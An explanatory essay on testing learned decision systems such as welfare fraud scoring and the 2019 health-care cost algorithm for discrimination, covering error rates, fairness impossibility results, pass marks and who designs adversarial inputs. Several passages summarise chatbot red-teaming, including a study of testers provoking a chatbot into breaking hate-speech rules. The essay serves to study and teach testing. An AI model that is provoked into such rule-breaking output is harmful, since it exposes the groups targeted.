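# Combining ethical red-team tests with functional tests before deploying a learned decision system

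## What functional tests and ethical tests each look for

A learned decision system is software trained on past data whose score or recommendation shapes a decision about a person or a case. Welfare offices use such systems to choose which claims to investigate, employers use them to rank applicants, and hospitals use them to pick patients for extra care. An organisation can test a system in two ways before releasing it. A functional test checks that the system meets its specification, which states what the system must do and how accurately, reliably and fast it must do it. An ethical test checks for wrongful effects on people, such as discrimination, whether or not the specification mentions them. Ethical testers often work as a red team, a group that tries to make a system fail so that its owner learns how it fails. They deliberately search for the inputs and conditions under which the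 system causes such effects.

### From a record to a decision

The system takes a record as input, which for a loan applicant might hold income, savings, employment status and the size of the loan. Training uses many old records, each paired with what later happened to that person, and adjusts the system until its predictions come close to those outcomes. The outcome it learns to predict is called the target. Given a new record, the trained system returns a score, usually an estimate of how likely the target is or how large it will be for that person.

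A score leads to a decision only once someone sets a threshold, and people above it are treated differently from people below it. If a welfare office lowers its threshold for a fraud investigation, it will catch more fraud but also investigate more honest claimants, even though the software hasn't changed. A test that ignores the threshold therefore misses part of the system.

The choice of target matters even more, because an organisation seldom has a direct measure of what it cares about. In an example from *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a bank wants to know who is creditworthy but settles for predicting the probability of a missed payment. Even then, the lender has to decide how many months of missed payments count as a default, one of several such choices that *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) describes. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas,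 2019) describes an employer who wants "good" sales staff, cannot measure how personable an applicant is, and ends up predicting sales figures. None of these choices is a blunder, but each replaces the real goal with something measurable, and unless someone checks that substitution, every later test will test only the substitute.

### Counting the errors

In an invented example, a system scores 200 people for possible benefit fraud, and the office later learns which of them committed it. The system rightly flagged 36 people and wrongly flagged 24. It rightly passed 96 and wrongly passed 44.

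| | Should be flagged | Should not be flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Passed | 44 | 96 | 140 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

Four measures follow from the table:

- The selection rate is the share of the group that the system picks: 60 of 200, or 30%.
- The false positive rate is the share of flags among the people who should not get one: 24 of 120, or 20%.
- The false discovery rate is the share of wrong flags among all flags: 24 of 60, or 40%.
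- The false positive share is the share of the whole group that gets a wrong flag: 24 of 200, or 12%.

The three error measures count the same 24 people and differ only in the denominator. An honest claimant who wants to know how likely she is to be flagged needs the false positive rate. A caseworker opening a flagged file needs the false discovery rate, since four in ten of those files concern somebody who did nothing wrong. The false positive share measures the burden on the whole community. An agency could report 12% and its critics 40%, and both would be correct, which is a good reason to distrust any "error rate" given without its denominator.

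Plain accuracy is less informative than any of these. The system classifies 132 of 200 people correctly, or 66%. Software that flagged nobody would classify 120 correctly, or 60%.

All the measures except the selection rate require knowing the correct answer for each case, which is often unknown. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes how the testing company ETS used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to sit a British English-language exam. ETS classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the Home Office began cancelling visas. Experts for the opposing sides later estimated the error rate at between 1% and 30%. That range is so wide that the false positive rate and the number of people who wrongly lost visas are close to unknown.

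An average over everybody can also hide a group that fares much worse. Suppose 150 of the 200 people are in group A and 50 are in group B, and the system wrongly flags 12 people in each group.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 26% | 42% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 13% | 40% | 20% |
| False discovery rate | 31% | 57% | 40% |
| False positive share | 8% | 24% | 12% |

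An honest member of group B runs three times the risk of an honest member of group A, so the overall figure of 20% describes neither. A common summary of such gaps is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Here it is 26 divided by 42, or 0.62. If the system selects people for jobs, the group with the lower rate has reason to complain, but if it selects people for investigation, the other group does.

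### Where red-teaming came from

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) repeats a suggestion that red teaming descends from the Devil's Advocate, whom the Catholic Church appointed from the thirteenth century to argue against candidates for sainthood. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. By the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the US military was formally using "red team" for the players who modelled Soviet behaviour. In the 1980s the National Security Agency brought the practice to computer security, where independent evaluators attacked classified systems to find weaknesses before a real intruder could.

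The AI industry took up the term "red-teaming" in earnest after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. There it mostly means provoking a chatbot into producing text or advice that it should not. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats this work as a specialised branch of security red-teaming. Majumdar and colleagues object that the practice has shrunk to hunting for flaws in the model, when red-teaming originally also involved questioning whether the plan addressed the right problem and whether a solution could work against the people it should serve.

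The older, broader sense of "red team" is the useful one for learned decision systems, because there is usually no attacker. The person the system wrongs is an ordinary applicant with an ordinary or slightly odd record. The red team has to imagine that person's case and ask whether the software, the threshold or the whole design would treat it badly.

### How the two kinds of test differ

A functional test checks a system against a written specification, for example that it must find 70% of fraudulent claims and return a score within two seconds. An ethical test checks it against a norm that holds whether or not anybody wrote it down for the project, such as a law against discrimination, a professional duty, or the claim that two equally ill patients deserve equal consideration. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Raji and colleagues tried to define functionality and found a problem with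 each definition they considered. A product can do everything its vendor promised and still not solve the buyer's problem. But if "working" means meeting the expectations of everyone with a stake in the product, the definition also covers everything an ethical test would look for.

The inputs also differ. A functional test needs representative inputs because it is meant to predict how the system will perform in ordinary use. A red team chooses inputs that are likely to cause failure, such as rare combinations of circumstances, incomplete records, or matched pairs. A matched pair is two cases that are alike except for one trait that should not change the decision, typically a legally protected characteristic such as race or sex. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) explains why a representative sample can miss what such pairs reveal. A bank's usual customers may not include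 the people its software would treat unfairly.

The reverse also happens. In another of their examples, older applicants tend to have more savings, so a lender's software that looks only at income and savings approves them more often. Savings is then a proxy, an input that stands in for a protected characteristic because the two are correlated. Testing a matched pair of applications that differ only in age won't reveal the gap, but counting approvals across the real population will. An ethical test therefore needs some representative data too, and results from that data should not be confused with results from cases chosen for their difficulty. If a red team finds thirty bad decisions in a hundred cases that it picked because they were difficult, it has learned that the system can fail and something about how, but not how often it will fail next month.

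Functional tests usually produce an average, which helps show whether the system is worth running. Ethical tests focus on whoever fares worst, such as group B above. Comparing results across groups can still miss unfair treatment. Galhotra and colleagues imagine software that approves a random 30% of one racial group and the 30% with the most savings in the other. The selection rates are equal, but savings affect the decision for only one group.

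Finally, the tests differ in who can judge a result a failure. Anyone with the specification and the figures can judge a functional test, and the engineer, the buyer and the vendor should agree. An ethical test has no such document. Gillespie and colleagues observe that AI companies rarely explain how they decide what counts as harmful. They add that social media platforms that relied on their own employees to make these judgments often underestimated the harms that women and racial minorities faced. An honest claimant who is investigated has grounds for complaint even if the system met its specification exactly, and it would be odd to let the people who wrote the specification dismiss that complaint.

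Functional failures can also cause ethical harm. Michigan's MIDAS software falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment fraud. One of the people flagged, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy before the state cleared him two years later. The system fails by both functional and ethical standards. Raji and colleagues use cases like it to argue that critics too often skip the question of whether a product works at all. They note that audits of hiring tools concentrate on the four-fifths rule, under which the impact ratio should be at least 0.8, and rarely mention whether the tool predicts anything about job performance. A tool that selected applicants at random would usually pass such an audit.

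### The health-care algorithm of 2019

MIDAS is an easy case because it did its job badly. A system that failed despite doing its specified job well is more instructive. US health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing attention and appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to choose who gets one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) examined one widely used product. The paper does not name the seller, but *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients* (Becker's Hospital Review), citing The Wall Street Journal, identifies it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

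Obermeyer and colleagues had scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. They also had the algorithm's inputs, its target, and the patients' later health records, which outside researchers almost never get. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If a patient scored above the 55th, the hospital sent their file to a doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

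The algorithm's stated purpose was to predict complex health needs, but its target was a patient's total medical cost over the coming year, which it predicted well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have nearly the same average costs, a property statisticians call calibration. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. At the median score, they were $5,147 and $4,995. The developers had left race out of the inputs. The Society of Actuaries also used cost prediction to measure accuracy when it compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including this one.

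But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Measurements of blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function and anaemia showed the same pattern, so the finding does not depend on diagnosis codes alone. The disparity arose because the software predicted costs rather than health. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. The paper's explanations include practical barriers to reaching care, patients' distrust of the health system, and bias among doctors. Whatever the reasons for the lower spending, software that predicts it will rate such patients as less needy than they are. Predicting costs more accurately would not fix this because, as Obermeyer and colleagues put it, "accurate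 prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health."

Two figures from the study, 17.7% and 46.5%, are widely quoted but often loosely described. Both are the share of Black patients among those whose scores put them above the 97th percentile. The 17.7% is the share under the original algorithm. The 46.5% comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill, as measured by their number of chronic conditions.

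Neither number is a selection rate, the share of Black patients who get help, although the phrase "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help" in the paper's abstract could be read that way. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute the higher figure to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but no retrained algorithm produced it. Obermeyer and colleagues did test a similar change, and the effect was smaller. They trained one new predictor on cost and another, in the same way, on the number of active chronic conditions. In the top 3% of scores, the share of Black patients was 14.1% with the cost target and 26.7% with the illness target.

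Predicting illness instead of cost made the algorithm only modestly worse at identifying expensive patients. The patients whom the illness predictor ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for the cost predictor's top group, but they had 14.8% of active chronic conditions, against 10.5%. After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. A revised target that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the bias by 84%, on the manufacturer's measure of excess illness among Black patients with equal scores.

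Doctors did very little to correct the algorithm's mistakes, so a hospital could not have relied on human review to catch them. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had kept its actual enrolment rate for each band of scores but chosen patients at random within each band.

Ragnedda and Ruiu describe the algorithm as "competently predicting the wrong thing", which is about right. It would have passed a functional test of its cost predictions but failed an ethical test of whether equally ill patients got equal scores. Testers could have run the ethical test before release, provided they had health records as well as bills.

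### Is discrimination an ordinary software defect?

Some software engineers would reply that the episode needs no special category. In *Software Fairness*, Brun and Meliou (2018) argue that fairness is like quality and security, so a team should specify it, design for it, test it and debug it. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) restates this position. Bias may reflect human discrimination, but it is also an ordinary defect, because the model has trouble labeling people in disadvantaged groups correctly.

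Engineers can fix some unfairness like any other defect. Brun and Meliou cite E-Verify, the US government system that employers use to check whether new staff may legally work. Because of errors in the underlying records, it rejected naturalised citizens at 30 times the rate of natural-born ones. Nobody needs a moral theory to see that the records should be corrected. *Fairness Testing*, a 2022 survey of 100 papers by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, defines a fairness bug as any imperfection that makes a system's actual fairness conditions differ from the required ones. Treating unfairness as a defect therefore forces someone to state a requirement exactly enough for a computer to check, and engineers can repeat the check whenever they change the code. Some of these checks work even when nobody knows the right decision for a given person, since a program can alter one trait in a record and test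 whether the decision changes.

Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the "required" fairness conditions are whichever ones the developers adopt, and the available definitions of fairness sometimes cannot all be met at once. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) also lists choosing what counts as a fair result among the field's hard problems, because the right choice varies with the domain. If the makers of the health-care algorithm had specified a fairness requirement, a natural one would have been that a given score should predict the same cost for Black and White patients. The algorithm met that requirement almost perfectly, so it would have had no fairness bug under this definition, and sicker patients would have kept losing their places to healthier ones.

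More testing against the same specification would not have exposed the problem either. Passi and Barocas explain that when the training and test data carry the same faulty labels, performance figures measure only how well the model predicts those labels and don't reveal the faults. Their example is arrests, which are a racially skewed record of who commits crime. A model that predicts arrests well will score highly on any test that uses arrests as the label.

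Defenders of the defect view can reply, drawing mostly on Brun and Meliou's own argument, that the root cause of a bias can lie in the requirements, and that engineers have always had to deal with wrong requirements. The health-care case supports this reply. Everybody agreed that the programme existed to help patients with complex needs, so an algorithm that overlooked need failed to serve its purpose, and that failure can reasonably be called a defect.

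The answer works less well when the purpose itself is in dispute. Passi and Barocas discuss American universities that predict how much of a discount each applicant needs in order to enrol, and then spend their scholarship money where it brings in the most tuition. One large award to a needy student becomes four small ones for wealthier students, who will pay the rest. The predictions may be accurate and the university may get what it wanted, while equally qualified poorer applicants lose out. From the university's point of view, no requirement at any level has gone wrong. Many people object, but any objection has to rest on a standard that the university never adopted.

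Ethical tests can reveal wrongs that would not appear in a defect report because the specification doesn't cover them. Ethical and functional tests share techniques but apply different standards, so a finding from an ethical test can become a functional test. For example, once a hospital accepts that patients with equal scores should be equally ill, it can add that requirement to the specification and check it on every new version. The red team can then look for wrongs that the specification still leaves out.

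## Choosing the harms, measures and pass marks before testing

An organisation planning an ethical test has to decide which harms to look for, how to measure each one, and what result a version must reach before it can be released (the pass mark). Functional testers can take most of this from the specification, but ethical testers have to write it themselves. They should finish before anyone has seen a result.

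### From the intended use to a list of failures

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes an audit that a company's own staff carry out while a product is still in development. Its five stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. During scoping, the auditors establish what the product is for, whom it will affect and what harm similar products might do. During mapping, they work out who built which part, interview those people and start a list of possible failures. During artifact collection, they gather documents such as a datasheet on where the training data came from and a model card on how well the model performs for different groups, and they can make the engineers write any that are missing. Most of the testing begins only after this. During reflection, the auditors compare the results with the aims they wrote down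 at the start.

The paper follows two invented clients through these stages. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool that screens reports of child abuse. Mapping reveals that the seemingly harmless booth would fail some autistic people and people from cultures with different norms about smiling. The company could fix that and go ahead. A false positive from the screening tool may separate a family, and a false negative may leave a child dead. Raji and colleagues accept that cancelling that project might be the right outcome.

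A description of the use has to cover the decision as well as the score. The welfare office in the earlier example should write down how many investigators it has, what they do when the system flags a claimant, and whether payments stop in the meantime. A wrong flag can leave a family unable to pay its rent if payments stop, whereas the claimant may never find out if an investigator only rereads the file. The list of people affected should also include people missing from the data, such as eligible people who stop claiming because they fear an investigation.

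The audit team lists possible failures using failure modes and effects analysis, a method that engineers use for aircraft and medical devices. The team searches the design for ways it could fail, works out what each failure would lead to, and looks for ways to prevent it. Raji and colleagues knew of nobody who had applied the method to the ethical risks of large AI products.

### Rating likelihood and severity

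The auditors then rate each risk as high, mid or low on an ethical risk chart, which combines how likely a failure is with how severe it would be. They judge severity from the social impact assessment and the interviews, and likelihood from adversarial testing, in which staff give the system inputs designed to provoke the failures on their list.

Results on deliberately difficult inputs are a weak basis for estimating likelihood, since they do not show how common a failure will be in ordinary use. A team would do better to estimate likelihood from representative records and use the adversarial tests to find which failures are possible. Before any testing, the rating is an informed guess, and the team should label it as one.

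A combined rating of severity and likelihood can also give a common nuisance and a rare disaster the same "mid" score. Aerospace engineers instead set a lower permitted likelihood for more severe failures. Raji and colleagues cite a standard under which a critical aircraft system may fail at most once in a billion hours of use. A welfare office can't test to that level, but it can rate severity and likelihood separately and test for the most severe harms, however unlikely they seem.

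Part of such a plan might look like this, with invented ratings and figures:

| Possible failure | Likelihood | Severity | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system flags honest members of one group more often | High | Medium | False positive rate in each group | Gap of at most 5 percentage points |
| Nationality alone changes the decision | Medium | High | Share of matched pairs with different decisions | None in 300 pairs |
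| A wrong flag stops a family's rent money | Low | High | Share of wrongly flagged families who would lose payments | None |
| Caseworkers cannot tell claimants why the system flagged them | High | Medium | Share of sampled flags that a caseworker can explain | At least 95% |

Finding no failures in 300 pairs shows only, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below about 1%, and even that requires the pairs to be a random sample.

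A plan that covered only bias would miss the last row. Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, built on the 2020 audit partly to address this kind of gap. They objected that its worked ethical review, for the smile detector, covered bias and privacy but left out contestability (a person's ability to challenge a decision) and most of the other values in AI ethics documents. Their framework arranges values in a circle and places those that tend to conflict, such as privacy and explainability, on opposite sides. It breaks each value down into criteria that an assessor can check, some by a number and others by whether the organisation follows a certain practice. Where criteria conflict, Yurrita and colleagues want people from outside the engineering team to help resolve the conflict.

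### Why the choice of measure is a value judgement

Raji and colleagues write that whether to worry more about false positives or false negatives depends on values, so an organisation must state its own before anyone can decide. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) note that the false negative rate (FNR), the share of the people a system should pick that it misses, is a suitable measure when the system hands out help. In a fraud investigation, the honest claimant cares about the false positive rate (FPR) and the caseworker about the false discovery rate (FDR). Amsterdam had to make such a choice for its welfare screening model.

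An office might try to avoid choosing by requiring all three rates to be equal across groups, but the arithmetic rarely allows it. Take a group of N people and let p be the share whom the system should flag. It misses a share FNR of them, so it rightly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) people. FDR is the share of flags that are wrong, so for every right flag there are FDR/(1 − FDR) wrong ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of wrong flags. To get the false positive rate, divide by the number of people whom the system should not flag, N × (1 − p). The N cancels:

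FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, published the same equation in terms of the share of flags that are right. If two groups have the same FDR and the same FNR but a different p, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose FDR is 40% and FNR is 30% in both of these groups:

| | Group C (p = 0.3) | Group D (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
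| People in the group | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| People the system should flag | 900 | 300 |
| Right flags | 630 | 210 |
| Wrong flags | 420 | 140 |
| People the system should not flag | 2,100 | 2,700 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5.2% |

The system catches the same share of fraud in both groups, and its flags are equally likely to be correct. But an honest member of group C is nearly four times as likely to be flagged as an honest member of group D.

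The office could raise group D's false positive rate to 20% by wrongly flagging 540 people instead of 140, but then 72% of the flags in that group would be wrong. It could instead lower group C's rate to 5.2%, but if the false discovery rate stayed at 40%, it would miss about 82% of the fraud in that group. Either change moves errors from some people to others, so somebody has to decide who should bear them. The values of p may also be unreliable. If past investigators searched group C harder, they will have found more fraud there, and the records will overstate the difference between the groups.

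This conflict became public in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova analysed data on 6,150 defendants and found that both claims held. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. If the false discovery and false negative rates were the same for both groups, those values of p alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.6 times the rate for White defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended, which widened the gap.

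Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 turn out to be positive cases, whichever group they belong to.
- Positive cases have the same average score in both groups.
- Negative cases have the same average score in both groups.

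No scoring method, whether applied by human judges or software, can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or p is the same in both groups. Meeting them approximately requires data that come close to one of these exceptions. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the impossibility results to any finite checklist of fairness criteria, so a team can't avoid the conflict by adding more measures to its plan.

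### Ways around the conflict

Bell and colleagues reply that hardly anyone needs exact equality. On five real datasets, they found many models that kept three measures within a small margin across groups, even where p differed moderately. Doing so was often easier when the system could pick only a few people. The equation helps explain why. Suppose the welfare office has so few investigators that it catches only 20% of the fraud in each group, with the false discovery rate still at 40%. The false positive rates fall to 5.7% for group C and 1.5% for group D, and the gap between them shrinks from about 15 percentage points to 4.

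That would meet the 5-point limit in the plan above. But an honest member of group C would still run nearly four times the risk, so the system would fail any strict limit on the ratio between the rates. Tolerances make the problem much more manageable, as Bell and colleagues argue, but the team still has to decide whether to limit the difference or the ratio, and that choice can change whether the system passes.

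More accurate predictions can also reduce unfairness between groups. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) proves that, when scores are calibrated for the population as a whole, a weighted sum of the gaps between groups equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a fixed number. That number is the group's share of the positive cases minus its share of the negative cases. Group C makes up 75% of the people the system should flag and 44% of the others, so its sum is 0.31 times the error. A more accurate model therefore has a smaller sum, while an adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged only moves unfairness from one measure to another. But gaps in opposite directions cancel in this sum, so a small total does not guarantee small gaps.

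*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) applies calibration to the scores and equal error rates to the resulting decisions, and shows that the two can then coexist. By the equation above, false discovery rates must still differ between groups with different values of p, so this would answer ProPublica's complaint but not Northpointe's defence. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that p is fixed. If people change their behaviour in response to the rule, equal error rates and equal false discovery rates can both hold. When predictions are imperfect, this requires p to end up the same in both groups, which a team working from old records cannot confirm before release.

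Some philosophers doubt that most of these measures capture fairness. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair procedure. Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* supports a similar conclusion with an example about coins. Each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. In room A, twelve coins have a 75% chance of heads and eight have a 12.5% chance. In room B, ten have a 60% chance and ten have a 40% chance. Half the coins in each room land heads. The false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rates are 10% and 40%, yet the algorithm wrongs nobody on the basis of their room. The example rules out all of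 the eleven criteria Hedden considers except calibration within groups.

Hedden accepts that a gap can still be evidence of unfairness, which seems the right way for a tester to treat one. A reply published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that the coin example does not carry over to most decision systems now in use, for which some of the rejected criteria may be necessary. The example differs from those systems largely because the labels on the coins are correct. A plan that relied on calibration alone would have approved the health-care algorithm of 2019, whose scores were calibrated for the wrong label.

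*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) recommends looking past the formal measures to the social conditions and policies around the algorithm. For the welfare office, that could mean continuing payments during an investigation. The false positive rates would stay unequal, but each false positive would do less harm.

### The four-fifths rule and small samples

American employers have had a ready-made pass mark since 1978. Under the federal guidelines on employee selection, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat an impact ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb for deciding which practices to scrutinize. Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* that an employer whose ratio falls short can still defend the procedure by showing that it is valid and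 necessary for the business. They examined the websites of 19 hiring-assessment vendors and found that three cited the rule.

Suppose an employer's system selects 50% of one group and 38% of another. The impact ratio is 0.76, which is below the mark. With few applicants, though, the difference may be luck. A significance test compares the gap with the amount of variation that chance would produce if both groups had the same underlying rate. With 200 applicants in the first group and 50 in the second, the system has selected 119 of 250 people, or 47.6%, and the calculation is:

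z = (0.50 − 0.38) / √(0.476 × 0.524 × (1/200 + 1/50)) ≈ 1.5

By convention, a gap is significant if z is above 1.96, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, only 5% of the time. This gap is not significant. With 200 applicants in each group and the same two selection rates, z would be about 2.4, and the gap would be significant. It would be no larger, but the employer would have more evidence that it wasn't due to chance.

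A non-significant result therefore does not show that the system is fair. With 200 and 50 applicants, the data are compatible with anything from a 27-point disadvantage for the second group to a 3-point advantage. If the true rates are 50% and 38%, a test of that size will detect the gap only about one time in three. Detecting it four times in five takes about 270 applicants in each group. The groups most at risk are often the smallest, so a plan that treats "not significant" as a pass is often most lenient for them. A stricter plan would fix the sample size in advance and require the whole range of compatible gaps to lie within the limit, so that a small sample makes the system less likely to pass.

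Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With 20,000 people in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49% differ significantly, although the impact ratio is 0.98 and few people would call the gap serious. Under the guidelines, a gap that satisfies the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in "both statistical and practical terms", and a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not significant. Results can also change with how the tester groups the applicants, for instance if she pools several jobs instead of testing each one.

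Raghavan and Kim (2026) are concerned that developers now use these tests as targets while building a model, whereas courts apply them in retrospect to decide whether a practice needs a closer look. Adjusting a model until its ratio reaches 0.8 ensures that ratio on the data used, but makes it much weaker evidence about the rest of the system's behaviour.

The rule may not stay in the federal regulations for long. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines rely on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to issue a final repeal of its guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that former leaders of the agency object, arguing that Supreme Court decisions have long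 treated this part of Title VII as enforceable. The Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring, because liability for disparate impact would remain after the guidelines are repealed.

### Fixing the pass mark in writing

Outside hiring, there is often no official number to use. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how close to parity a system must come, but they don't give an answer. Safety engineers usually define a level below which they consider a risk tolerable, and Raji and colleagues suggest that similar standards could develop in ethics. Until they do, each organisation has to choose its own figure and justify it, for example by how much harm a wrong flag does to a household.

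Any pass mark proves little if the team chooses it after seeing the results. A team that had already seen the results for groups C and D could accurately report that the false discovery rates are equal and call the system fair. With eleven criteria to choose from, plus several thresholds and ways of dividing people into groups, a team that wants a pass will usually find a combination that the system passes.

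Repeating the test has a similar effect. Suppose the true selection rates for the employer with 200 and 50 applicants are 50% and 38%. About 40% of samples that size will have an impact ratio of 0.8 or higher by chance. If the team draws a new sample after every failure, it will pass within three attempts nearly 80% of the time without changing the system.

This can happen even when everyone involved is honest. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they are auditing, and the launch date has usually been set by the time the results arrive. A dated document lets the auditors hold their colleagues to criteria set before testing. It should state the measure, the groups, the decision threshold, the number of cases, the pass mark and how many attempts the team may make.

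A fixed plan could stop a team from acting on a harm that nobody foresaw, and finding such harms is much of the reason for having a red team. In the audit process described by Raji and colleagues, the auditors update the list of failures with those found in adversarial tests. The team can add the new harm, choose a measure and a pass mark for it, record the date and the reason, and then test on cases that weren't used to discover it. Adding a harm is different from relaxing an existing pass mark after the system has failed to meet it. If the team now believes that the original mark was too strict, it should say so in the record, next to the failed result.

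## Who should design the adversarial and biased inputs

After an organisation sets its pass marks, it needs people to devise cases that might make the system fail and to judge the results. It can ask its developers, a separate internal team, paid outside experts, professionals from the domain, people subject to the decisions, or the public.

Most research on who should design these inputs concerns chatbots, which testers attack by typing messages. The findings apply only partly to learned decision systems, where testers invent a record or alter a real one, then check the resulting score and decision. Skill at wording messages is of little use there, but knowing how people live and what they would consider unfair is useful in both settings.

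### What each group knows and misses

| Group | What they know | Access they need | What they tend to miss | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | The code, the training data and past bugs | Full access, which they already have | Harms that follow from their own assumptions | They judge their own work |
| Internal test team | The organisation's systems and plans | Code, data and decision rules | Harms outside the organisation's own categories | Their employer wants to launch |
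| Paid outside experts | Test methods, and how similar systems have failed | A working copy of the system and its documents | Local practice and effects on households | They want the next contract |
| Domain professionals | How real records go wrong and what follows a decision | A way to enter cases and see results | How the software works, and what clients don't tell them | The system may change their workload or their jobs |
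| People subject to the decisions | What a wrong decision does, and circumstances that records leave out | A way to enter cases, with each input explained | Harms to groups other than their own | They may want softer treatment for cases like theirs |
| The public | A wide range of lives and skills | A version that exposes no personal data | Harms that take inside knowledge to find | Prizes reward numerous or dramatic findings |

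Developers should test first, because they can do it with little effort while the design is still easy to change. But they will rarely write a case that challenges an assumption they don't know they have made. The developers of the 2019 health-care algorithm made such an assumption when they used costs as a measure of need.

A separate internal team avoids having developers test their own work, but it still has the same employer as the developers. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, summarise the usual complaints about in-house red teams: they aren't sufficiently blinded, they prefer the developers' categories of harm to those that users would name, and their members are too alike. According to Majumdar and colleagues, most employees who do this work also have limited proficiency in languages, history, law or ethics.

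Outside experts can fill some of those gaps. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, list independence among the company's reasons for using them. They also report that OpenAI's internal teams generally make the first decisions about what to test, and that early access to a model can give outsiders an advantage in their own research or business. A tester who values that access has a reason not to annoy the company. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) raises a similar worry about auditors in general, who may do better commercially if they avoid challenging the status quo.

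Domain professionals know things that specifications leave out. A caseworker might know that a cleaner with three employers will have payslips that never quite match the tax record, and that the mismatch looks like fraud. But caseworkers meet claimants in an office, so they may know little about what happens at home after a payment stops.

### Whether a tester's background changes the results

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a red team's composition among the factors that can significantly influence what it finds, but there is little direct evidence for this. The closest to a direct test is *STAR* (2024), in which people tried to make a chatbot break rules against hate speech and stereotyping. Testers who belonged to the group being attacked got the chatbot to break a rule in 41% of attempts, compared with 35% for outsiders. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about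 10% of the time. Counting only breaches of the rule the tester was targeting, outsiders did slightly better, at 29% against 26%, but that gap could easily be chance too.

Background had a clearer effect on judgement. Raters from the group concerned thought the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of dialogues, compared with 40% for other raters. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, not a significant difference. A ten-point gap between judges could easily decide whether a version reaches its pass mark. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight methods of judging harm to identical chatbot outputs and similarly found that changing the method or its cutoff changed the measured attack success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust.

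A program can compare the decisions in a matched pair, but people have to judge whether an explanation would make sense to a claimant and whether two cases are alike in every way that should affect the decision.

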